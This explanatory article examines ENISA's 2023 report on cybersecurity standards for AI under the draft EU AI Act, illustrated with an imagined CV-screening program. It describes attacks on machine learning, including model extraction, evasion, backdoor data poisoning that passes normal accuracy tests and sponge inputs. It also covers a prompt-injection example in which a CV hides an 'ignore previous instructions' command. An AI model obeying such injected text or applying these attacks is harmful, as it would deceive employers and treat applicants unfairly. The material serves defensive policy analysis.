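# ENISA's 2023 report on the cybersecurity of AI and standardisation for the EU AI Act

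## The draft AI Act and the European standards system in early 2023

*Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* is a report on technical standards that can help protect artificial intelligence (AI) systems against attack. P. Bezombes, S. Brunessaux and S. Cadzow wrote it for the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA), which has supported the EU's cybersecurity policy since 2004. ENISA published it on 14 March 2023. The press announcement followed on 27 April, the date that ComplexDiscovery's *Minding the Gap?* gives for it.

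ENISA's report, written by three authors, lists existing and planned standards, compares them with the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's proposed AI Act, and identifies where standards are missing. The European Commission and its research service, the Joint Research Centre, commented on drafts, and an ENISA expert group on AI cybersecurity helped validate the report. According to its legal notice, the report was published for information only. It had no legal force, and its main intended readers, standards bodies and public authorities, were free to ignore it.

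ENISA's report analysed the AI Act while the EU's two legislative chambers were still rewriting the Commission's proposal of April 2021. In October 2022 the Czech presidency of the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments sit, was circulating a fourth compromise version. The European Parliament adopted its own amendments on 14 June 2023, three months after the report came out. Bezombes and colleagues worked from the Commission's original text, and some of the wording they examined, including that of the main article on cybersecurity, later changed.

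### How a standard gains legal effect

Under EU product law, legislators set general requirements, such as that a product must be secure, and leave the detail to standards, which are documents in which experts agree on requirements, measurements or methods. The European Commission describes the procedure in its published answers on AI standards. The Commission first sends European standards bodies a standardisation request, a formal order that sets out the legal requirements the new standards should cover. Committees of experts then write the standards. Commission officials may attend the meetings and raise problems early, but they do not draft the text. Once a standard is finished, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

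A European standard produced in this way is called a harmonised standard. Once it is cited in the Official Journal, it gives rise to a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must presume that a product which follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission says this shifts the burden of proof, because the authority must then show that the product breaks the law. Article 40 of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the draft AI Act, applied the same mechanism to AI. The presumption applied only to the requirements covered by the standard, so a company that followed a standard on record-keeping would not be presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements.

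The European Commission's press release on the draft AI Act named CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI, meaning AI that the Act subjects to its strictest product requirements because of its intended use. The draft's list of high-risk uses included "screening or filtering applications" for jobs (European Parliament, 2024). The Commission included these systems because they can appreciably affect people's careers and livelihoods.

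Suppose a company wants to sell a program that ranks job applicants. It must first complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, including an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. Without a harmonised standard, the company must decide what is appropriate, choose its own tests and defend both choices. Under the draft's fourth annex, it must also describe its solutions in detail in the technical documentation. If an authority later disagrees, the company can rely only on its own reasoning. If there is a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited, the company follows it and names it in the documentation, and an authority that doubts the system's compliance must prove its case.

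Under draft Article 43, providers of employment software assessed their own systems whether or not they applied a standard, so the standard would not have spared this company an outside inspection. Applying standards made a bigger difference for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. A provider that applied harmonised standards could choose to assess itself, but one that applied none, or only parts of them, had to bring in a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated for such checks.

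Harmonised standards remained voluntary. Where they were missing or insufficient, draft Article 41 allowed the Commission to adopt "common specifications", technical rules with the same legal effect. A provider that did not follow these specifications had to justify that its own solution was at least equivalent.

### The bodies that write the standards

Much of the technical work on AI standards takes place in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their joint committee on information technology has one subcommittee for security, SC 27, and another for AI, SC 42. An ISO/IEC standard creates no presumption of conformity by itself, however widely companies use it. CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, the three European standards organisations the EU recognises, must first adopt it as a European standard.

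CEN and its electrical engineering counterpart, CENELEC, run two joint committees relevant to the cybersecurity of AI. JTC 13 is responsible for cybersecurity and data protection. According to Bezombes and colleagues, its main job is to turn international security standards, especially those from SC 27, into European ones, and it writes its own where it finds a gap. JTC 21, set up in June 2021, does similar work for AI with the output of SC 42, and it also advises other committees that deal with AI in their fields. Attacks on AI models concern both committees because they require expertise in both security and AI.

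ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, has had a group on the security of AI since 2019. By early 2023 the group had published reports on subjects including types of threat, the security of data supply chains, possible countermeasures and the role of hardware. These reports were studies meant to promote understanding of the problems and to prepare requirements for any later standards that might be needed.

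The Vienna Agreement allows CEN to adopt ISO standards as European ones, and the Frankfurt Agreement allows CENELEC to do the same with IEC standards. This reduces duplicate drafting, but international committees do not write standards to fit EU legislation, so even a sound standard may not meet the law's requirements. The Commission therefore prefers international standards where they match the AI Act and requests new ones where they do not. The two agreements also explain why the ENISA report, which concentrates on standards that the EU could harmonise, focuses on ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC and ETSI and covers other active bodies only briefly.

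### What the draft Act required

The central provision was draft Article 15, "Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity", which applied only to high-risk systems. Bezombes and colleagues observe that this reverses the usual order in cybersecurity. A security analyst normally estimates how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do before deciding on protection. The draft Act started from the system's purpose instead. Article 15 set no requirements for systems outside the high-risk categories, even those that were very easy to attack.

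The Commission's draft required high-risk systems to have a level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity suited to their intended purpose, and to maintain it throughout their life. The article's fourth paragraph required systems to be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions had to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. For weaknesses specific to AI, they had to include, "where appropriate", measures against data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws. Data poisoning means altering the training data to change how a model behaves. An adversarial example is an input altered, often only slightly, so that the model makes a mistake. The article did not define "model flaws".

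An engineer cannot build to Article 15 alone, because it contains no thresholds or test methods. It does not specify, for example, how many manipulated CVs the CV-screening program may misjudge before it counts as insecure. This is normal for EU product law, which leaves such figures and methods to standards. But it made the practical meaning of Article 15 depend heavily on documents that nobody had yet written or, in some cases, knew how to write. Under recital 51, part of the draft's explanatory preamble, providers should also take account of the underlying infrastructure, since an attacker may come in through an ordinary server.

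Draft Article 13 required the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider had tested the system and which the customer could expect. They also had to state any known or foreseeable circumstances that might affect that level. Article 15 referred to accuracy metrics that the provider must declare, but named no equivalent for cybersecurity. Without an agreed measure, two providers of CV-screening programs could each report a tested level of cybersecurity, and an employer would have no way to compare them.

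Draft Article 42 offered a second route to the presumption of conformity, through cybersecurity certification. The EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act provides for European certification schemes for information technology, with three assurance levels (basic, substantial and high). If a high-risk AI system held a certificate or statement of conformity under such a scheme, and the Official Journal had published the reference, authorities would presume that the system met the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. As with standards, the presumption applied only to the requirements that the certificate or statement covered.

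This second route was not yet usable in practice for AI. Bezombes and colleagues note that nobody had officially requested a certification scheme for AI, and that it was still undecided whether and how the three assurance levels could apply under the AI Act. ENISA, whose work includes certification schemes, was examining whether an AI scheme was needed and feasible, according to its April announcement, *Mind the Gap in Standardisation of Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence*. The law now in force keeps the certificate route, as the European Commission's *Article 42* page shows.

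### The attacks behind the requirements

Bezombes and colleagues concentrate on machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Attackers can target both the examples and the finished model. The authors sort the possible attacks by the three classic goals of information security: confidentiality (data stay secret), integrity (data stay correct) and availability (data stay accessible). Their selection of attacks draws on a white paper from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and an earlier ENISA study of machine learning. The imaginary CV-screening program can illustrate each attack.

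In an attack on confidentiality, the attacker tries to steal the model or the data behind it. An "oracle" attack does not require breaking into the system, because the attacker sends in carefully chosen inputs and studies the answers. A competitor could submit thousands of invented CVs, record the scores and use them to train a copy of the program (model extraction). The same technique can reveal whether a particular person's CV was among the training examples (membership inference) or recover information about the training data (inversion). What an attacker learns this way can also help to prepare evasion or poisoning later. The model's internal values may also leak through an employee's mistake or a supplier's poor security.

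Draft Article 15 covered model theft poorly, because copying a model does not alter its use or performance, and the article did not name theft as a threat. The general duty to reach an appropriate level of cybersecurity still applied. Recital 51 also mentioned attackers who compromise a system's "security properties", but a recital imposes no duty of its own. The law now in force expressly names confidentiality attacks and model poisoning, as the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert records.

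Integrity covers the two best-known attacks on machine learning. In one of them, evasion, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and looks for a small change to the input that produces a large change in the result. Bezombes and colleagues compare this to an optical illusion for the algorithm. For example, a job applicant might discover that replacing a few words with synonyms, which a human recruiter would barely notice, lifts a CV from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Whether this applicant is an "unauthorised third party" is debatable, since anyone may apply for a job. The question was less important because the draft separately covered adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause a mistake, regardless of who sent them.

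In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data or the model itself. Someone with access to the stored examples could add CVs that contain a rare phrase and mark them all as excellent. The trained program would then favour any applicant whose CV contains the phrase and treat everyone else normally, which makes the back door hard to find by ordinary testing. Machine learning can use so much data that checking it by hand is impossible, and the authors call for specific procedures to trace where data come from and check their quality.

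Attacks on availability put the system out of action. A crude attack submits an input in a format that the program cannot handle. A more refined one uses a "sponge example", an input designed to make the model use far more computing time than usual. A few hundred CVs of this kind, uploaded shortly before an application deadline, might delay the ranking of all the others. Draft Article 15 did not name this attack, but slowing a system until it stops arguably alters its "performance".

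According to a footnote, attacks that are not specific to AI can damage the same three goals even more severely. An intruder with a stolen administrator password could copy the CV-screening model, change its training data and switch it off without knowing anything about machine learning.

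## March 2023: how the report mapped standards to the draft Act

### What the authors included

An earlier ENISA study distinguished three connections between AI and cybersecurity: people attack AI systems, defenders use AI to protect other systems, and criminals use AI to attack other systems. Bezombes and colleagues covered only attacks on AI systems, so their survey excluded, for example, a standard for software that uses AI to detect intruders in a company network.

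The report's focus on machine learning narrowed the survey further, because the draft Act's definition of AI also included statistical methods and "expert systems", which work from stored knowledge and rules. The reasons given were that machine learning dominates current applications and has weaknesses of its own. A program that scored job applicants by fixed rules could also have been high-risk under the draft, but its maker would find little in the report beyond advice on ordinary software security.

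The report focused on standards that the EU could harmonise, so it did not analyse most of the other existing documents on AI. A survey by the StandICT project had found more than 250 from standards bodies of all kinds, with very little consistency among them, and the authors thought that many more were missing. The report briefly mentioned the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had released in January 2023. It also gave only a brief mention to a project on machine learning in aircraft by SAE International, an engineering association, although the authors found it very similar in scope to a standard that JTC 21 was planning. Where the report identified a gap in the standards that the EU could cite, a suitable document may therefore already have existed elsewhere.

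The report distinguishes a narrow and a broad sense of "cybersecurity". The narrow sense covers protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an AI system's components, data and processes throughout its life. The broad sense adds what the report calls trustworthiness characteristics, such as robustness, accuracy, human oversight and transparency. JTC 13 works on the narrow sense and JTC 21 on the broad one.

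Bezombes and colleagues started from the narrow sense of cybersecurity but also considered the broad one, because the two overlap. For instance, a recruiter who oversees the CV-screening program may notice that applicants who use the same odd phrase keep rising to the top, and so uncover a poisoning attack. Logs of the program's decisions help to trace such an attack, but they probably contain sensitive data and need protection themselves. The report covers eight requirements of the draft Act and describes how security affects each. The drawback of the broad sense is that a standard can count as relevant to cybersecurity without containing any defence against an attacker.

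### Drafts that outsiders could not read

While surveying this wider field, ENISA found it "almost impossible" to get access to the documents, especially those still under development. It could judge the relevance and maturity of such documents only by their titles. This seriously limits a survey meant to find gaps, because a draft called "testing of AI" may or may not contain a usable security test.

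The complaint was about the landscape as a whole, so the authors may still have read some of the ISO/IEC and European drafts they analysed. At least one author seems to have been close to the work. UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI* names a Scott Cadzow, presumably the report's S. Cadzow, as chair of ETSI's technical committee for securing AI.

Access to the standards work remained contentious. According to a European Ombudsman case file, representatives of a complainant who was finishing a report on AI standardisation met the Commission in January 2025 and asked about the transparency rules of CEN and CENELEC. Outsiders can comment on a draft European standard at the public enquiry, when national standards bodies collect comments and vote, but by then the committee has made most of its choices. Some information circulates earlier, including through the *Artificial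 Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of the European trade union confederation (ETUC). The newsletter, which had reached its twelfth edition by December 2025, gives groups outside the committees news of the work so that more of them can take part.

### The argument that AI is software

The report's main argument starts from the premise that AI, despite some peculiarities, "is in its essence software", so measures that protect software can also protect AI. Many such measures already exist in general-purpose standards, meaning standards not written for AI. Standards bodies therefore mainly have to explain how the existing standards apply to AI.

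The mapping relies mainly on three standards. ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to manage information security by identifying the risks to its information, deciding how to treat them and continually checking that the treatment works. ISO/IEC 27002 describes individual security controls, such as restricting access and keeping logs. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* treats both as relevant to confidentiality, integrity and availability. It treats ISO 9001, on quality management, as especially relevant to integrity and availability, because a company's data is harder to poison when the company has good procedures for checking it.

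The company with the CV-screening program can do much of this without any knowledge of machine learning. It can limit how many employees may change the training data, record every change, keep backups and cancel the passwords of people who leave. These steps would protect the program against the intruder with a stolen password and against some of the AI-specific attacks.

Bezombes and colleagues concluded that the three standards can "partially mitigate" the risks, and they called the premise that AI is software an assumption. ENISA's press announcement was even more cautious. It limited the observation to the "software layer" of AI and said that what applies to software "could be applicable to AI".

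The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency took a similar position a few months later. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring describe AI as "a type of software system" and conclude that manufacturers must treat security as a core requirement from conception. The agency also warned that machine-learning code is particularly difficult and expensive to fix after release, according to OODA Loop's *US CISA Urges Security by Design for AI* (2023). This is a reason to apply software security rules early, but it also means that repairing flaws after they are found, one of the usual remedies, works less well for AI.

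### Data manipulation and data poisoning

*Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* uses data poisoning to illustrate the need for guidance. Software engineers have long dealt with data tampering, and good practices exist for it. But a quality assurance standard would call this "data manipulation", so a company looking for protection against poisoning could read about a suitable measure without realising that it helps. Bezombes and colleagues suggest guidance explaining that poisoning is a form of data manipulation, either in a separate document or in the next edition of the existing standard.

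ENISA claims that such standards deal with poisoning "at least to some extent", which depends on when the attacker acts. Suppose the company stores 100,000 old CVs for training and an employee secretly changes the labels on 500 of them. Ordinary controls work well here, because the log shows who changed the files and a comparison with the backup shows which ones were changed.

The same comparison would find nothing wrong if the company had collected the CVs from public websites where the attacker had already planted the 500 false ones, because the files would not have changed since the company downloaded them. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) warns that developers will probably discover poisoned public data only after training, if at all, and requires them to document where the data came from. It recommends recording at least the source, such as the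 web address, and the date and time of collection, so that developers can check later whether a reported attack affected their data. Keeping such records is a conventional practice, which supports ENISA's argument. But the records help a company to trace poisoning that somebody else has reported, and do little to keep the false CVs out.

### Limits the authors acknowledged

Bezombes and colleagues list several limits to their own argument. The most important for the AI Act is that organisations, not systems, comply with ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 9001. Draft Article 15 placed its requirements on the system. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate shows that the company manages information security in an orderly way, but not whether an applicant can fool the CV-screening program by swapping a few synonyms.

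The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022) asked for technical specifications on the design and development of AI systems, with "objectively verifiable criteria" and workable methods for assessing compliance. As a management standard, ISO/IEC 27001 does not contain such criteria for a machine-learning model, so it could hardly have given a provider the presumption of conformity for the whole of Article 15.

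*Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* proposed addressing this gap with a risk analysis of each system. It named two existing documents that could support the analysis. One was ISO/IEC 15408, on evaluating the security of IT products, and the other was an ETSI method for analysing threats and vulnerabilities, which ETSI was revising to include AI. The analysis would at least identify the synonym attack as a threat, but the company would still need a way to measure how well the program resists it.

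Another limit is that many models are opaque. In ordinary software, a reviewer can read the rule that gives an applicant ten points for a degree and correct it if it is wrong. In a trained model, the equivalent rule may be spread over millions of numbers that nobody can read in this way. Quality checks that depend on understanding the program are therefore less effective.

AI systems also include more than software. They depend on hardware, infrastructure, people and procedures, and ENISA thought all of these needed specific guidance. This limit weakens the argument less than the other two, because security standards already cover servers, buildings and staff.

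### Prompt injection as a counterexample

Prompt injection, an attack that Bezombes and colleagues did not list, poses a more fundamental difficulty. It targets large language models, the text-generating models behind chatbots. A developer combines instructions and outside material in one text, the prompt, and an attacker hides further instructions in the outside material. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, uses recruitment software as an example. The company instructs the model to score each CV against the job's requirements. One applicant includes hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for an interview, and the model may do so.

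An older attack on databases, called SQL injection, looks much the same. Someone types a database command into the name field of a web form, and a badly written website runs it. Developers can reliably prevent this with a "parameterised query", which keeps the website's own command separate from the user's text, so the database can never run that text as a command.

A language model receives one sequence of text, predicts what comes next, and makes no inherent distinction between the developer's words and the applicant's. Researchers are trying to train models to prioritize real instructions, or to mark outside material as data. These methods make attacks harder, but David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

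The post is directly relevant to the inference that, because AI is software, what protects software also protects AI, though it does not discuss ENISA's report. Parameterised queries work because databases can keep commands and data separate, an ability that a guidance document cannot give a language model.

The same post contains the best reply to this objection. David C recommends precautions around the model, most of which a security engineer would recognise, such as limiting what the model can do, using fixed rules outside the model to block dangerous actions, and logging enough to notice an attacker's failed attempts. A model that reads emails from strangers should have no more privileges than the strangers. So software security can limit the damage even if the flaw in the model is permanent.

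How well the reply works depends on the system. Limiting the CV-screening program's privileges would stop a hidden instruction from deleting files or sending other people's CVs to a stranger. But it would not stop the program from giving the applicant an undeserved top score, because scoring CVs is the program's job. The employer would need another check, such as a recruiter who reads the highest-ranked CVs. David C suggests that a language model may be unsuitable for the task if the remaining risk is too high.

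British policy accommodates both positions. The UK government justified a separate code for AI by citing its "distinct differences to software", including data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no direct access to the system. But it also tells companies to treat the code as an addendum to its code of practice for software. In practice, both the AI code and the ENISA report start from software security and add to it. They differ on how far they can do this by explaining existing measures and how many new measures are needed.

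### Fourteen standards and ten requirements

The report's annexes show how little of that addition existed in March 2023. Annex A.1 lists 27 entries from the ISO/IEC 27000 series on information security, counting amendments and corrections. They cover subjects such as incident response, cloud services and the competence of security staff, and no title mentions AI. Annex A.2 lists 33 more documents, mostly on AI and big data, of which 16 had already been published. Only one of these titles contains the word "security", and that document is about big data.

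ISO/IEC 27090 was meant to give guidance on security threats to AI systems and on ways to detect and mitigate them, but it was still at the preparatory stage. A related document on security and privacy in AI use cases, ISO/IEC TR 27563, had reached the committee stage. Bezombes and colleagues thought it premature to assess the effect of either.

Annex A.3 is the actual map. It sets 14 standards relevant to JTC 21's work against ten requirements of the draft Act, with a cross wherever the authors saw a connection. JTC 21 planned to adopt ten of the standards from ISO/IEC and to develop two itself. The other two were the existing ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 9001. Six of the 14 rows give an idea of the whole:

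| Standard | Date in the annex | Requirements with a cross |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989, AI concepts and terminology | July 2022 | All ten |
| ISO/IEC 27001, information security management | 2022 | Cybersecurity, quality management |
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management system | December 2023 | Quality management, conformity assessment |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2, robustness of neural networks | December 2023 | Robustness |
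| CEN-CENELEC, risk catalogue and risk management | First quarter of 2025 | Risk management, conformity assessment |
| CEN-CENELEC, AI trustworthiness characterisation | First quarter of 2025 | Transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, conformity assessment (record-keeping has a question mark) |

The ten requirements correspond to the ten items in the European Commission's draft request, all due by 31 January 2025. The two standards that JTC 21 had to write from scratch were due at about that time. Cybersecurity was a separate item in the draft request, and CEN and CENELEC were to consult ETSI about contributing to it, but the annex lists no standard dedicated to the cybersecurity of AI.

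Six standards have a cross under cybersecurity, but their titles suggest weaker coverage than that number implies. Three of them supply terminology, a general framework or an overview, and have crosses under all ten requirements. ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 9001 are general-purpose standards. The sixth, on trustworthiness characterisation, did not yet exist. Coverage is weak partly because the annex covers JTC 21, while ISO/IEC 27090 was on JTC 13's list.

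The crosses are also a rough measure, because they do not show how much of a requirement a standard covers and the report does not apply them quite consistently. Three standards on data quality have a cross only under data governance, although the report treats good data quality as a defence against poisoning and gives ISO 9001 a cross under cybersecurity. ISO/IEC 27001 has no cross under record-keeping, although the report notes elsewhere that the 27000 series deals with event logs.

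A second review from the same spring, *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023), supports the general picture. It examined the standards JTC 21 was considering and found that the international ones already partly covered the draft Act's requirements. New European standards were planned for many of the remaining gaps, but companies could not yet build products to them.

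Annex A.4 does the same for 21 ETSI documents. Nine concern networks that manage themselves, and others cover privacy or the security of connected consumer devices. ETSI's reports on securing AI are the closest to the subject, but they appear only in the main text. Five had been published and seven more were in progress, including a stable draft on security testing and an early one on tracing AI models. ETSI's group was also discussing possible new work on testing and certification because of the draft AI Act and the Cybersecurity Act.

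## March 2023: the gaps it found and its eight recommendations

Bezombes and colleagues addressed the first of their eight recommendations to all organisations and the next three to standards bodies. The last four, grouped under preparation for the draft AI Act, name no addressee. They are presumably meant for the EU institutions and national governments, because some of them call for research funding and consistent legislation, which standards bodies cannot provide.

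The report neither ranks its recommendations nor sets deadlines for them, although the Commission's draft request set a deadline for the standards. ENISA's press announcement came closer to a ranking. It listed the first four as "key recommendations", mentioned assessors' skills and the overlap with other laws separately, and left out research funding. That omission is strange, because standards bodies cannot make up for immature research by drafting better documents.

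### Shared terms and guidance

In early 2023 there were too many definitions of AI, including those in two ISO/IEC standards, an ETSI report on threats and the US risk management framework. If two standards bodies define AI differently, a company cannot tell which of their standards apply to its product. Bezombes and colleagues warn that without common terms, "the first risk to cybersecurity would be not understanding each other".

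Recommendation 1 is therefore for a harmonised terminology that includes the trustworthiness characteristics and a taxonomy of attacks on AI. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* does not suggest who should start the work. The gap looks smaller in a footnote than in the main text, because the footnote adds that ISO/IEC had published its two terminology standards in mid-2022 and that JTC 21 intended to base all its work on ISO/IEC terms. The remaining work was to get everyone else to use the same terms and to agree on names for the attacks.

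Data poisoning shows why the names matter. ENISA's table of attacks puts all poisoning under integrity. NIST (2025) classifies poisoning as an attack on availability when it ruins a model's overall performance, because nobody can use the model any more, and as an attack on integrity when it changes a few chosen results. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) had already made the same distinction. An assessor using ENISA's table and another using NIST's classification could file the same incident under different security goals and then look for different defences.

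Recommendation 2 follows from the argument that AI is software. In it, ENISA asks standards bodies for technical guidance on applying existing software security standards to AI. The guidance should cover defences at several levels, including the infrastructure in front of the AI system, where generic standards may often apply with little change. For the CV-screening program, a server that limits how many files one visitor can upload would hinder both model extraction and attempts to overload the program. This doesn't require a new AI standard, but guidance is needed to explain how upload limits help protect AI systems.

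### Metrics and tests for machine learning

All software makes mistakes, but Bezombes and colleagues give three reasons why they are harder to deal with in machine learning: the range of possible inputs is too large to test exhaustively, the model is opaque, and a small change in the input can greatly change the result. When the CV-screening program rejects a good applicant, the employer may be unable to tell whether this was an ordinary error or an attack.

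Recommendation 3 is that standards should reflect these features. One suggestion is to combine the model with other hardware or software that limits the harm from a failure. The report's example is a supervising system that switches off a self-driving car when it detects abnormal conditions. Adding such a component, according to the report, changes the security risks of the whole system. For instance, an attacker who learns how to trigger the supervising system might be able to stop the car at will.

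*Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* also suggests using reliable metrics and gives an example based on precision and recall, which apply to systems that sort cases into classes. Precision is the share of the cases the system assigns to a class that belong there. Recall is the share of the cases belonging in the class that the system assigns to it. If users know the expected range of each value, a value outside that range may indicate an attack.

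Suppose that 1,000 qualified people apply for a set of jobs, and the CV-screening program shortlists 900 of them along with 100 unqualified people. Recall is 0.90, because 900 of the 1,000 qualified applicants were shortlisted. Precision is also 0.90, because 900 of the 1,000 people shortlisted are qualified. An attacker can keep qualified applicants off the shortlist or get unqualified ones onto it.

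| Invented case | Qualified people shortlisted | Unqualified people shortlisted | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 900 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Attack hides 200 more qualified people | 700 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.875 |
| Attack hides 3 more qualified people | 897 | 100 | 0.897 | 0.900 |
| Attack adds 200 unqualified people | 900 | 300 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Attack adds 3 unqualified people | 900 | 103 | 0.90 | 0.897 |

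An employer would notice a fall in recall from 0.90 to 0.70, but would hardly notice one from 0.90 to 0.897. If the program finds each qualified person with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, recall varies by chance between groups of this size, with a standard deviation of about 0.009. Hiding three people lowers recall by only a third of that. An applicant who wants to get rid of three rivals has no reason to hide anyone else, so the check would probably miss the attack. This is why Bezombes and colleagues call the check more efficient against large-scale attacks than against specific ones.

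The check also takes staff time. To calculate recall, the employer must know how many qualified people the program rejected, so a recruiter has to read at least a sample of the rejected CVs. A fall in recall may have an innocent cause, such as a new kind of applicant.

Later work supports the distinction between mass and specific attacks. According to NIST, monitoring measures such as precision and recall usually reveals poisoning that degrades the whole model, but targeted poisoning is "notoriously challenging" to defend against. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusager, 2026) tested both kinds on three simple types of model, using small images of handwritten digits and clothing. The indiscriminate attack gave wrong labels to randomly chosen training images. Mislabelling 20% of the digits this way cut the logistic regression's accuracy from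 90% to 83%. The random forest lost less than one percentage point, so the metrics showed little, but the attack had also done little harm.

For the targeted attack, the two researchers stamped a white 3×3-pixel square on some training images and gave them all the same label. The trained models then put between 97% and 100% of stamped test images into that class. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the random forest misread every stamped digit, while its accuracy on ordinary digits stayed at about 95%. The experiment used old, simple models and a conspicuous mark, so the exact rates are weak evidence about modern systems. But it does show that a model with a back door that works every time can still pass a normal accuracy test.

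More careful measurement can catch some targeted attacks. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* describes an attacker who degrades only the recognition of stop signs, and advises choosing test metrics carefully for this reason. In the invented example, if the three hidden applicants all came from one college, and the program had been shortlisting nine of its ten qualified graduates, recall for that college would fall from 0.90 to 0.60. The employer would see the drop only by measuring recall for that college separately. Bezombes and colleagues present precision and recall as a general check, and accurately defined metrics as a precondition for more advanced measurements.

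"Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation" is a little untidy in its account of the available metrics. It lists four documents on metrics or testing, but two of them, judging by their titles, are about critical security controls and the role of hardware. It leaves out ISO/IEC TS 4213, which covers the assessment of classification performance, although it lists that document elsewhere as already published. Even ISO/IEC TS 4213, however, would not have provided a measure of resistance to attack. Draft Article 9 required providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, and providers would have had to choose these themselves.

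### The lineage of data and components

Recommendation 3 also covers lineage, the record of where data or a component came from and what has happened to it since. The company behind the CV-screening program might buy CVs from two suppliers, translate some of them, generate artificial ones to fill gaps, and use all of this to train a model it downloaded. If one supplier later reports that an attacker tampered with its files, the company needs to know which versions of the program were trained on them. Bezombes and colleagues write that lineage "cuts across most threats", because every outside source of data or software adds risk.

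The report contradicts itself on how well standards cover the traceability and lineage of data and AI components. According to Chapter 4 and the executive summary, standards do not fully address the subject. According to Chapter 5, various standards or drafts cover it well, including the drafts on AI management systems and data quality, but the problem remains largely unaddressed "in practice". If standards are missing, committees must write them, but another document will not help much if companies are ignoring good standards that already exist.

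The dates partly resolve this. In March 2023 both of the named examples were unfinished. The annexes expected the AI management standard in December 2023 and the parts on data quality between July 2023 and February 2025, so companies could hardly have put them into practice yet. On this reading, the published standards had a gap that the drafts were about to fill, and the open question was whether companies would use the new standards. Recommendation 3, however, asks only for lineage to be "reflected" in standards and does not mention their use.

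### Two sets of standards for the same property

Robustness falls under both JTC 13, which handles cybersecurity, and JTC 21, which handles AI. Bezombes and colleagues feared that the cybersecurity and AI sides would write different standards for the same characteristics, such as robustness and explainability. A provider could then pass one robustness test and fail the other.

Adversarial examples show how cybersecurity work overlaps with testing and oversight. If security experts discover that applicants can fool the CV-screening program with synonyms, the developers need to change how they train and test it, and the recruiters who oversee it need to know what to look for. ENISA expected some requirements from such a threat assessment to belong in the AI standards on testing and oversight, which a cybersecurity committee does not write.

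Some characteristics also conflict. An employer that tells rejected applicants exactly which words lowered their scores is transparent, but it also helps the next applicant manipulate the program. If one standard assesses transparency and another assesses security, neither has to specify how much the employer should reveal. For this reason, the report called for a "global and coherent approach" to conformity assessment. It also noted that existing standards on trustworthiness lacked assessment methods and sometimes technical requirements and metrics.

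Recommendation 4 is weaker than the analysis in Chapter 4, where ENISA highly recommends a unified approach and says that the organisations must clarify who is doing what. The recommendation asks only for liaisons between the AI and cybersecurity committees, so that AI standards take account of security concerns. Committees can exchange drafts and comments through a liaison, but this does not settle which of them writes the test for robustness. ENISA also strongly discourages the European standards organisations from "negative competition", while accepting that some competition is inevitable.

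### Risks that depend on the system and the sector

The same type of attack can require very different defences. A sticker that makes a car misread a stop sign can kill someone within seconds, but a recruiter has time to check a manipulated CV. Bezombes and colleagues conclude in recommendation 5 that providers should identify risks and choose security requirements by analysing each system, supported where needed by sectoral standards, which apply to one industry. These should build on horizontal standards, which apply across industries. General information security already has one such sectoral standard, ISO/IEC 27019, which covers security controls for energy utilities.

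This analysis was especially important because the draft Act classified systems by purpose, not by the likelihood and impact of an attack. Two employers might use the same CV-screening program, one for 30 applicants a year and the other for 50,000 who swap tips online. Both uses would fall into the same class, although the second is much more likely to attract manipulation.

The two approaches are compatible if the classification first determines who has a duty and the security analysis then determines what that duty requires. Draft Article 15 allowed this because it required solutions to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. The executive summary also stresses that the risk assessment of a high-risk system must include cybersecurity.

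ENISA called it a matter of debate how far an assessor could judge compliance by horizontal AI standards and how far by sectoral ones, without settling it. The question was significant for JTC 21, whose standards had to cover both recruitment software and border control.

### Defences that were not ready for a standard

Some attacks did not yet have a settled defence that a standard could describe. Bezombes and colleagues list adversarial examples, the measurement and certification of robustness, and the machine-learning side of data poisoning as areas of active research. Committees could draft early documents, such as a 2021 ISO/IEC report on the robustness of neural networks, but would probably have to keep revising them. Research results were also hard to compare because each method worked under its own special conditions.

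The history of defences against adversarial examples supports this caution. NIST reports that researchers bypassed ten detection methods in one study and thirteen defences in another. A standard that had prescribed one of these would have given providers a presumption of conformity for a defence that did not work.

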